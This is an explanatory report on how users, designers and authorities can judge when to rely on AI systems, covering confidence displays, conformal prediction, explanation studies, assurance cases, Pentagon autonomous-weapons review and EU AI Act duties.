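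A hundred checks also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a user finds five errors in 100 outputs, the rate of noticeable errors could be from about 2 to 11 per cent. If the user notices only half of all errors, the true rate could be between about 3 and 23 per cent. The sample has to be random, too. Users tend to check the outputs that look odd, which is a sensible way to catch mistakes but shows little about the outputs that look fine. A user with time for 50 checks could check 40 suspicious outputs and ten random ones, and count the errors in each group separately.

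Feedback may also arrive late, especially feedback about misses. When a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the false alarm fairly soon, but a missed cancer may not be found for months, and then perhaps at another hospital. Lehman and colleagues could count the missed cancers only because they had access to the cancer registries. Operators therefore tend to see a system's false alarms much more clearly than its misses.

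Most radiologists would also have seen too few cancers to learn much from them. Of the 271 in the study, 136 had no cancers among their mammograms. The other 135 averaged about 23 cancers each, of which they missed three or four. If the software changed the share of cancers caught by two percentage points, each of these radiologists would have caught about half a cancer more or fewer over the whole study, which is too small a difference for anyone to notice.

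Operators' responses to a system can also change the evidence about it. The four-site sepsis study counted a case only if the patient had signs of organ damage and clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. A patient with sepsis who never received this treatment would not have counted as a miss. An alert could also be counted as correct only because it prompted treatment. Suppose 13 in 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and the alerts lead doctors to treat another five whose organ damage has another cause. The records would then show 18 correct alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their 2026 study, but found that the recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small there.

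Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. A ward could record every alert and what the nurse found before treatment began, then review a few randomly chosen patients who had no alert. It could also show new staff real cases the system missed, as simulators show pilots rare failures. But individual operators can't solve the problem of rare errors without someone to combine their records with other people's.

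### When there is no correct answer to check

All these remedies assume that somebody can eventually find out whether an output was right. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that this assumption fails when AI writes military plans or predicts what an enemy will do. He accepts reliability as a standard for systems that identify vehicles, describe current conditions or summarise information. But a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, and it can succeed despite bad reasoning.

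Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A *puzzle* has a right answer, which more data and computing power can help to find, while a *mystery* has no objectively correct solution. The location of an enemy battalion is a puzzle, but its commander's intentions may be a mystery. So a system's past accuracy on puzzles is a poor reason to trust its answer to a mystery.

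He also draws on an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Greater reliability does harm only when the share of errors that users miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If a system makes ten errors in 100 outputs and an alert user catches eight, two get through. If a better version makes three errors and a complacent user catches none, three get through. But if it makes only one error, at most one gets through, even if the user never checks.

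Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings, rather than judging reliability. This fit has three parts. *Representational fit* is whether the team detects and presents the relevant information accurately and intelligibly. *Inferential fit* is whether it produces plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action. *Adaptive fit* is whether those explanations support timely decisions, and whether the team revises its view as results come in. Commanders and their staff would assess all three in every round of decisions and watch for signs that their understanding was diverging from events.

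This describes well what a planning staff should pay attention to. Operators who ask only how accurate the model is could easily miss that they have framed the problem wrongly, or that they no longer question the model's first explanation. But fit doesn't replace reliability as completely as Pfaff suggests. Saying that a team is good enough for a particular mission is still a claim about how well it will perform, and it needs evidence. Tate's definition of trustworthiness already covers whether the intended users will use a system correctly, so testing the team doesn't require abandoning that standard.

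Exercises could provide some of the evidence. Several staffs could plan the same operation, some with the software and some without, while the opposing side changed its plan halfway through. Observers could measure how long each staff took to notice the change and abandon its old assessment. This would test adaptive fit and show how reliably the team adapts.

Many questions that seem impossible to check have parts that can be checked. Suppose a language model generates an assessment that an enemy is preparing to cross a river, citing three reports of bridging equipment nearby. An analyst can check whether the reports exist, describe bridging equipment and come from more than one source. The analyst can also ask what else could explain the equipment, such as an exercise, and what the enemy would do next if each explanation were true. These checks can't prove what the enemy intends, but an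 invented report would be a good reason to reject the assessment. Plans allow similar checks. In the Air Force's DASH-3 exercise, evaluators could judge whether a plan was viable without knowing whether it was the best one.

A staff can score forecasts too, provided that they are specific and written down in advance. "The enemy is becoming more aggressive" is too vague, but "there is a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will move boats to the river by Friday" is specific enough. One such forecast proves very little, since an event with a 70 per cent chance often doesn't happen. With many forecasts, the staff could check the model's calibration, then score their own forecasts the same way to see whether the model's are better.

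Operators need many forecasts to tell whether a system is overconfident, and these can be hard to get. Suppose a system gives each of ten independent events a 70 per cent chance when the real chance is only 50 per cent. At least seven will still happen about one time in six, so the system can look accurate by luck. With 100 such events, at least 70 would almost never happen. A headquarters might make 100 forecasts about supplies and vehicle movements in a month, but very few about whether an enemy will start a war, and a good record on the first kind may not carry over to the second.

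A commander's response can also make it hard to tell whether a forecast was right. If the model predicts that the enemy will cross a river, and the enemy stays put after the commander reinforces the bank, nobody may ever know whether the forecast was wrong or the reinforcements deterred the attack. Doctors who treat a patient after a sepsis alert can face the same uncertainty. Pfaff's argument is strongest for decisions like these. The staff can still judge the evidence and reasoning behind the forecast, and the commander can look for a response that would be tolerable if the forecast turned out to be wrong, such as moving a reserve closer to the river without stripping the rest of the front.

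## Which aids help users judge when to rely on the system?

Designers can build help into the system itself. Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether their lease lets them leave early, and the assistant answers yes. It could add four kinds of information:

| What the aid tells the user | Example | What the tenant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely this answer is to be right | "I am 70 per cent sure" | Ask a lawyer if a mistake would be expensive |
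| The reasons for the answer | "Clause 12 allows it with two months' notice" | Read clause 12 |
| The system's known limits | "I sometimes miss later amendments" | Look for an amendment |
| The outcomes of past answers | "17 of my last 20 answers about leases were right" | Expect a similar record, if this lease is similar |

An aid is useful if it leads to better decisions, not merely if it changes how much people trust the system.

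### How sure the system sounds

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, but users normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much users lose by not seeing the probabilities. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on trivia. For the exam questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

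Then 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions, with the model's answer and its usual explanation. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' in two ways. For *calibration error*, they sorted the answers into bands by confidence, measured the size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged these gaps, so overconfidence in one band can't cancel out underconfidence in another. They also calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one.

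| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

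People who saw the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. People were also too confident, especially about the exam questions.

Some of that overconfidence comes from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63 per cent of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85 per cent would have been right about the model in general but 22 points too high in this experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, because someone could expect too many right answers and still notice which ones were doubtful.

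In a second experiment, 179 other people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with none. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

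For the "matched wording" rows in the table, Steyvers and colleagues simulated wording that matched the model's probability by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" for probabilities up to 65 per cent, "somewhat sure" from 65 to 75 per cent, and "sure" above that. The difference between people's calibration error and the model's shrank by 71 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 48 per cent for PaLM2. With GPT-4o mini, people were better calibrated than the model.

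These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people's calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203, a 38 per cent reduction in the difference. A new experiment with cut-offs fixed in advance would give a fairer estimate.

The matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the exam questions, since knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't give them a better one. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants got 51 per cent right after seeing the model's answer, and the model got 52 per cent. Across both exam models, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

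All three models are now old, and the experiment can't show whether newer ones state their confidence more accurately. Evidence that newer models get more answers right wouldn't settle that question, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always sounds sure doesn't help users find the 5 per cent it gets wrong. Buyers should test how well stated confidence matches correctness in the version they use.

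### When a displayed probability helps

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It displays 90 per cent confidence for half of them and gets 45 of those right. It displays 50 per cent for the rest and gets 25 right. A user who accepts every answer gets 70 right.

An expert who would get 80 per cent of each half right without help does better by accepting the system's answers to the first half and answering the second half unaided. That gives 45 + 40 = 85 right answers, more than either the expert or the system would get alone. A novice who would get only 35 per cent right would end up with about 62 this way, and would do better to accept all of the system's answers.

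The display also has to be accurate. If the system assigned the two percentages to answers at random, it would be right 70 per cent of the time in each half. An expert who trusted the display would then end up with 35 right answers from the system and 40 of their own, or 75 in total, which is fewer than they would get by ignoring the system. Even an accurate display is little use to an expert who tends to get the same questions wrong as the system. If the expert got only 40 per cent of the doubtful half right, answering those questions themselves would bring the total to 65, fewer than the 70 the system would get alone.

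A displayed probability helps only if it is calibrated and the user can do better than the system where the system is weak. The user needn't already know the answer, but can look it up or ask someone else, as a tenant who reads "70 per cent" can call a lawyer.

In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues similarly argue that an accurate display could help most on battlefields and in other places where conditions change quickly, because people's trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability. Those are also the places where accuracy is hardest to maintain.

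### Conformal prediction

A system can also show a set of possible answers instead of one by using conformal prediction, which Aaron Roth described at the National Academies workshop. In his example, a program may be unable to tell whether a blurry photograph of a small rodent shows a squirrel, a weasel or a muskrat, but it can safely rule out a truck.

To build such sets, a developer could take 1,000 labelled photographs that the program didn't see in training. The developer gives each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program assigned to the correct label. A high score means the program thought the truth unlikely. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 951st as the threshold. (This is 95 per cent of 1,001, rounded up, because the next photograph counts as one more case.)

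Suppose the threshold is 0.92. For each new photograph, the program lists every label with a score of 0.92 or less, meaning a probability of at least 8 per cent. If it gives squirrel 97 per cent, the list contains only squirrel. If it gives squirrel 50 per cent, weasel 30 and muskrat 15, the list contains all three, and the user can see from its length that the prediction is uncertain.

As long as new photographs resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right label at least 95 per cent of the time on average. A poor program will produce longer lists, but this guarantee holds even if its probabilities are badly calibrated, which is a big advantage over displaying those probabilities.

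Users can easily misread the 95 per cent, though. Suppose half the lists contain one label and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half contain several labels and always include the right one. The average is 95 per cent, but a user who sees a single label should be only 90 per cent confident in it.

A change in the mix of photographs can also lower the average. Suppose 960 of 1,000 photographs were taken by day and 40 by night. If the lists contain the right label for 950 of the daytime photographs and none of the night ones, the program still reaches 95 per cent. If the user then works more at night, raising the number of night photographs to 300 in every 1,000, the figure drops to about 69 per cent, and nothing on the screen would show the drop.

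The developer can set a separate threshold for night photographs, but needs at least 19 labelled ones. With fewer, the only way to guarantee 95 per cent is to list every possible label. Groups can also overlap, as when a photograph is both dark and from an old camera. Roth described a newer algorithm that handles overlapping groups and adjusts when the data change. Its success rate approaches 95 per cent in each group over a long run of cases, so it may still do badly just after a change.

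### Reasons that users can check

In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised, and its advice improved their decisions. Adding explanations, which might have let them spot a bad answer by its bad reasoning, didn't improve their decisions further.

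In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see more of a model's workings were less able to detect and correct its errors (cited in Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*). The experimenters suggested that the participants had too much information to take in.

An explanation is most useful when the reason is easier to check than the answer. Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether a lease allows something. If the system says "Clause 12 allows it," the tenant can read that clause and may find that it covers only business tenants. "Leases of this kind usually allow it" sounds just as reasonable but gives the tenant nothing to look up.

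Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the National Academies workshop about an experiment that followed this principle. Her team left the AI's suggestions unchanged but showed people more of the information about the situation that the AI had used to make them. People performed better at the task and could tell more easily when the AI was mistaken, although they trusted its abilities less. Similarly, if a route planner shows that its route depends on a bridge being open, a driver who knows the bridge is closed can reject the route without understanding how the planner works.

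### Deciding before seeing the answer

Designers can also make users think first. Marusich and colleagues describe three ways to do this: ask for the user's decision before showing the AI's, delay the AI's answer, or show it only on request. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose between designs by asking its users might pick a less effective one.

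Marusich and colleagues also cite a study of computer-aided detection, which had disappointing results in mammography clinics. People missed fewer targets when they searched an image themselves before the computer's marks appeared than when they saw the marks from the start.

Deciding first also lets the user see whether the two answers agree, which is useful evidence. Suppose a user and a system each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 64 and both wrong on four, so they will agree on 68 and be right on 94 per cent of those. On the other 32, the user and the system are equally likely to be right. If the user has time to look up 32 answers, these are the best ones to check, and doing so will raise the number of right answers from 80 to 96.

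Comparing their own answer with the system's helps users only if they decide before seeing the system's answer. Someone who sees it first may adopt it, and their agreement is then little evidence that it is correct. The comparison also helps less if the user and the system tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Thinking first takes time, so it makes more sense for a diagnosis than for the spelling of a street name.

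### Stated limits and past results

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about a system's limits stops them trusting it too much. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The study showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each came with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

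Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot.

The fifth group, which was warned about this weakness, trusted the predictions more than the people who saw no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67 out of 100. They may have found a developer who admits faults more credible, or may just have felt better informed. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the warning, because the fifth group had also seen examples. The difference between their ratings and those of the group that saw the same mix of examples without the warning was small enough to be chance.

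Whether the warning improved calibration depended on which measure of the AI's performance the researchers used as the benchmark. They found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but this is only weak evidence that people didn't learn, because they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. Participants also didn't make their own diagnoses, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have led to better decisions.

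How closely people's trust matched the AI's performance depended more on which cases they saw than on what they had learned beforehand. Ventura and colleagues divided the cases into five packages, which explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the information given beforehand explained about 3 per cent. Part of this difference probably comes from how the gap is calculated. If everyone rated every prediction 70, they would be perfectly calibrated on a package where the AI was right 70 per cent of the time and 20 points off on one where it was right half the time, even if no one had noticed how accurate the AI was. The packages explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

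Other experiments that Ventura and colleagues cite also found that people's trust and reliance often depend more on the accuracy they observe than on the accuracy or confidence they are told about. Showing users the system's mistakes may therefore help. A tenant can easily forget a warning that the assistant sometimes misses amendments, but will probably look for missed amendments after seeing it miss one.

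A display of past results can do this for many cases at once, if it separates results by kind of task and shows how many cases it covers. The number of cases matters because 17 right answers out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. The display could also include the user's own choices. If a paralegal learned that they had rejected 12 of the assistant's last 30 answers about leases, and that ten of those 12 were right, they would know to reject fewer. Somebody has to find out which answers were right, though, and that is often the hardest part.

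### Correcting misplaced trust during use

A system could also estimate the user's trust as they work and step in when it seems too high or too low. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this and tested it with 15 people on tasks in hiring, finance and law. The software kept running estimates, each between 0 and 1, of how trustworthy the chatbot was and how much the user trusted it. It based the second mainly on whether the user accepted the chatbot's answers. If the two estimates differed by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software displayed a warning and could also instruct the chatbot to correct or explain its answer.

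Researchers hidden from the participants inserted mistakes, chose the instructions and recorded the events that raised or lowered the chatbot's score. Over 144 steps, the standing warning to check the output carefully had almost no effect. When people who seemed to trust the chatbot too much saw only this warning, their trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. When the chatbot's answers got worse, users' trust scores didn't change in 16 of 25 cases.

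Correcting the answer narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases of apparent over-trust, while adding an explanation narrowed it in only one of four. The scoring made this result likely, so it is weaker support for corrections than the counts suggest. The researchers counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which raised its score towards the user's trust. The user's trust also rose in three of the six cases. Adding an explanation left the score unchanged and usually made the user more trusting, so the gap tended to grow.

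Raising the chatbot's score is reasonable if the answer improved. But a system that can recognise and fix a mistake should do so however much the user trusts it. Warnings and explanations matter most when the system can't fix the mistake, and the experiment provides little evidence about those cases.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to know when to step in. The chatbot's score started at 0.925, its model's result on a general knowledge test, so every participant seemed to trust it too little before asking anything. The two scores then differed enough to warrant intervention in 103 of the 144 steps. A user who sees warnings on seven out of ten answers will probably stop reading the warnings. Ding and colleagues describe the experiment as a trial of the software, and it didn't measure whether participants made better decisions.

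### Does agreeing with the AI show good judgement?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to much of this research. They point out that researchers often measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance by how often people follow the AI's advice.

That measure can be badly misleading. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right. One user follows exactly those 80, while another follows 60 of them and all 20 wrong ones. Both follow the AI 80 per cent of the time, which matches its accuracy, but the first makes 100 good decisions and the second makes 60. Researchers can avoid this by reporting over-reliance and under-reliance separately, along with how good people's final decisions were.

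Benk and Sokol's main objection is harder to answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the AI's answer, but should not have been asking which path was shorter. Waiting, turning back or calling someone with more experience might have been better than taking either path.

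Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is useful when people know the options, the goals and what counts as a right answer, as with exam questions. They argue that researchers have extended it to medical, legal and financial decisions without checking whether those conditions hold. A patient may not know what they want from a treatment until they talk it through, and the AI may change their mind during the conversation. Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people work out their goals and options, and decide whether to delegate the choice at all.

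This is a good reason not to judge an aid only by whether it makes people trust correct answers. A display showing "99 per cent sure that the left path is shorter" would have made the hiker more confident but no safer. Aids can still help with the parts of such decisions that people can check, such as whether a lease has an amendment or a path has shelter.

Benk and Sokol's own proposal also needs testing, and they offer no experiment. They want to judge decisions by the process rather than the outcome, and acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice successful. One injury is weak evidence about the quality of a decision, but results over many decisions are stronger evidence. Researchers could give some hikers a tool that recommends the shortest path and others a tool that first asks about the weather and their equipment, then compare how many in each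 group get home safely.

Field experiments of this kind have been rare. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust in automated systems and found no field studies. The experiments took place in laboratories or online, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. The laboratory studies therefore included few of the people most likely to gain from a displayed probability, those who can do better than the system where it is weak.

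## What do policymakers and commanders need before they authorise use?

Policymakers and commanders have to decide whether the evidence about a system is strong enough to permit a particular use, given what could go wrong. Each decision covers many users, and other people usually bear the consequences. Suppose a commander has to decide whether an AI system may guard an airbase by detecting and shooting down hostile drones. According to the National Academies committee, the commander would first want to understand expected behaviour, boundary conditions, failure modes and consequences.

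Expected behaviour includes how often the system will make mistakes. Suppose testers report that it destroys 95 per cent of hostile drones and wrongly fires at one in every 10,000 friendly aircraft. The commander should expect a wrong shot about every 200 days at a base with 50 friendly flights a day, but only about every 96 years at an outpost with two a week. The commander therefore needs to know how much friendly traffic there will be as well as the test result. Testers would need about 30,000 friendly flights without a wrong shot to support their figure, by the rule of three, so the commander should also ask how many of those flights were simulated.

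Boundary conditions are the limits within which the evidence applies, such as the weather, the kinds of drone and the airspace. Time limits are easy to forget. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An authorisation should settle this, for instance by requiring the drones to turn back or request new instructions.

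The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, from 2012, listed many failure modes, including human error, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The commander needs to know what the system does after each of these. If it loses radio contact, for example, it might hold its fire or keep shooting. A malfunction may disable one unit, while a cyber attack could affect every unit that runs the same software.

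US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. That would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident. A failure rate measured on ordinary flights doesn't cover an enemy's attempts to make the weapon fail.

The committee also wants to know who assesses each risk, who may accept it or halt the project, and who is accountable if the system fails. When several AI systems work together, it wants an assessment of the whole network as well as each part.

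### Whose confidence, and how much

The committee recommends Tate's framework, in which a system is *assured* when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise it for specified uses. Assurance therefore depends on whose confidence is needed, how much confidence they need given the risks and benefits, and how much the evidence justifies.

For example, 3,000 friendly flights without a wrong shot would put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the airbase system's rate of wrong shots. An officer who controls a test range might accept that bound for a trial over empty desert with unmanned targets. The commander of a busy airbase shouldn't, because at 50 flights a day it could mean a wrong shot every 20 days. Tate notes that a system passes through a series of such decisions on its way into service, and each needs its own argument.

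Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It dependably does its job well when people use it correctly.
2. It dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people use it correctly.
3. The people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly.

He compares machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. An authority may have to refuse a trustworthy system because nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy.

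Tate argues that developers can't "build in" trust, as many companies and officials say they should, because trust also depends on the person who does the trusting. A maker can make a garment durable or a watch accurate without consulting anyone, but the people with an interest in a self-driving car need different evidence. The vendor wants to know that it will make a profit and that its legal liability is acceptable, a regulator wants to know that the car obeys the law, and other road users want to know that it won't hit them. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, which may have reassured passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

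Explanations don't solve this problem either, because one that helps an operator decide when to rely on a system may be useless to a regulator. Tate expects that developers will need a lot of trial and error with users, customers and the public to find out what works for each group.

Design cannot guarantee trust in an AI system, but it can make that trust much easier to justify. If an air defence system at an airbase records every aircraft it detects and why it fired or held its fire, investigators can check its decisions. A system without such records might be just as accurate, but the commander would have less reason to think so.

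The framework's main weakness is that it leaves the meaning of "sufficient" confidence to an authority that may also want the system. That authority can declare a poor system assured by setting a low standard. Tate proposes putting the standard and the argument in writing, so that other people can at least see what the authority accepted.

### A short assurance case

An *assurance case* is a written argument that states a claim about a system, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long used them for safety and cybersecurity. Tate wants testers to plan their tests around the evidence the assurance case needs.

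MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect in September 2026. Pentagon teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, put it through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code, and record which model and version they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety.

The office's claim might be that, for the next six months and with this version of the agent, no more than one in 1,000 changes that go live will contain a serious fault. With invented figures, the case could look like this:

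| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts a serious fault in at most 2% of changes | Experts examined 150 varied changes and found no serious fault | Real changes may be harder |
| Automated tests catch at least 80% of those faults | The tests caught 88 of 100 planted faults | Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones |
| Reviewers catch at least 75% of the rest | A rule requires review, and the reviewers have had training | Nobody has counted how many faults they catch |

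If all three steps hold, the share of changes that go live with a serious fault is at most

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.001

or one in 1,000, as claimed.

The claim is weakest where it relies on the reviewers. A rule requiring review is evidence that someone will look at each change, but not that they will find what is wrong with it. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, only 13.6 per cent of paid testers refused a planted dangerous command. If the office's reviewers did no better, about one change in 290 would go live with a serious fault, more than three times the rate in the claim.

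The office could test this step by slipping 40 faults that the automated tests had missed into ordinary reviews, then removing any that remained before the changes went live. If reviewers caught 36 of the 40, that would support the figure of 75 per cent. It matters that the tests had missed these faults, because they are probably the hardest to find, and reviewers who are good at spotting obvious faults may do badly on them.

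The official who authorises the agent should also recognise that the whole case is less certain than any one of its steps. If the evidence justifies 95 per cent confidence in each of the three figures, it may justify only 85 per cent confidence that all three are correct.

### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

Since 2012, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 has required a special review of some autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The department last revised the directive in January 2023. An official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*.

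Under the 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

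For the first decision, the officials have mostly designs and plans. They check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They also check that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and will stop or request instructions if it can't, and that the developers have a plan for realistic tests. Before the weapon enters service, they look for results from such tests, suitable training, and controls that operators can readily understand. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of these requirements, but not the legal review.

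Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, and so are some supervised systems that defend staffed bases and crewed ships and vehicles against sudden attack. The system at the airbase might therefore be exempt if an operator supervised it. It would still need testing, but the commander couldn't assume that three senior officials had examined it.

Whether a weapon needs the review can also depend on how the military uses it. Just Security describes a drone, the Altius, that can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of its maker, Anduril, an operator still decides whether it attacks. If a military dropped that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon. An official who authorises such a drone should ask how easily someone could remove the operator's decision and who would have to approve the change.

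The standard of human judgement is also hard to use as a pass mark because it has no formal definition. In 2016, American diplomats at the United Nations explained that the right level depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a missile attack on a ship leaves much less time for human judgement than a planned attack on a depot. But it means that two groups of officials could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence without either breaking the rules.

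Outsiders can't easily check how strictly officials apply the directive. In 2023 the department told a reporter that it couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). It was still saying little in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The department could publish how many weapons officials have approved, refused or exempted without revealing the weapons' weaknesses. Those counts would show Congress whether the review ever stops a weapon.

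President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but there seems to be no public sign of a new version yet. The order doesn't specify which parts of the review should change. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It also requires that no company be able to materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, so commanders would know when a system needs retesting.

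Other Pentagon policies are already moving towards more autonomy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In April, the military approved new targeting principles that describe future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current systems. People who monitor a system need different evidence from people who start each action, because they have to know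 whether they can notice a wrong decision and stop it in time.

### Civilian duties and voluntary promises

Civilian authorities have tried several ways to get evidence from developers. The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. After the sale, developers must keep collecting data on the system's performance.

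These duties don't apply yet. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't cover AI used solely for military purposes.

For most stand-alone uses, the developer itself will assess whether the system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. A hospital or bank will get instructions and documentation, but not necessarily an outsider's test results. The data that must be collected after sale could be more informative than the developer's assessment, because it will cover real users.

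Illinois relies on independent audits of large AI developers. An audit can be much better evidence than a developer's own statement, but its value depends on what the auditor does. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its written safety plan can confirm that it ran the planned tests. The auditor would have to repeat some of those tests to confirm the results, and look for missing tests to judge whether the plan was adequate.

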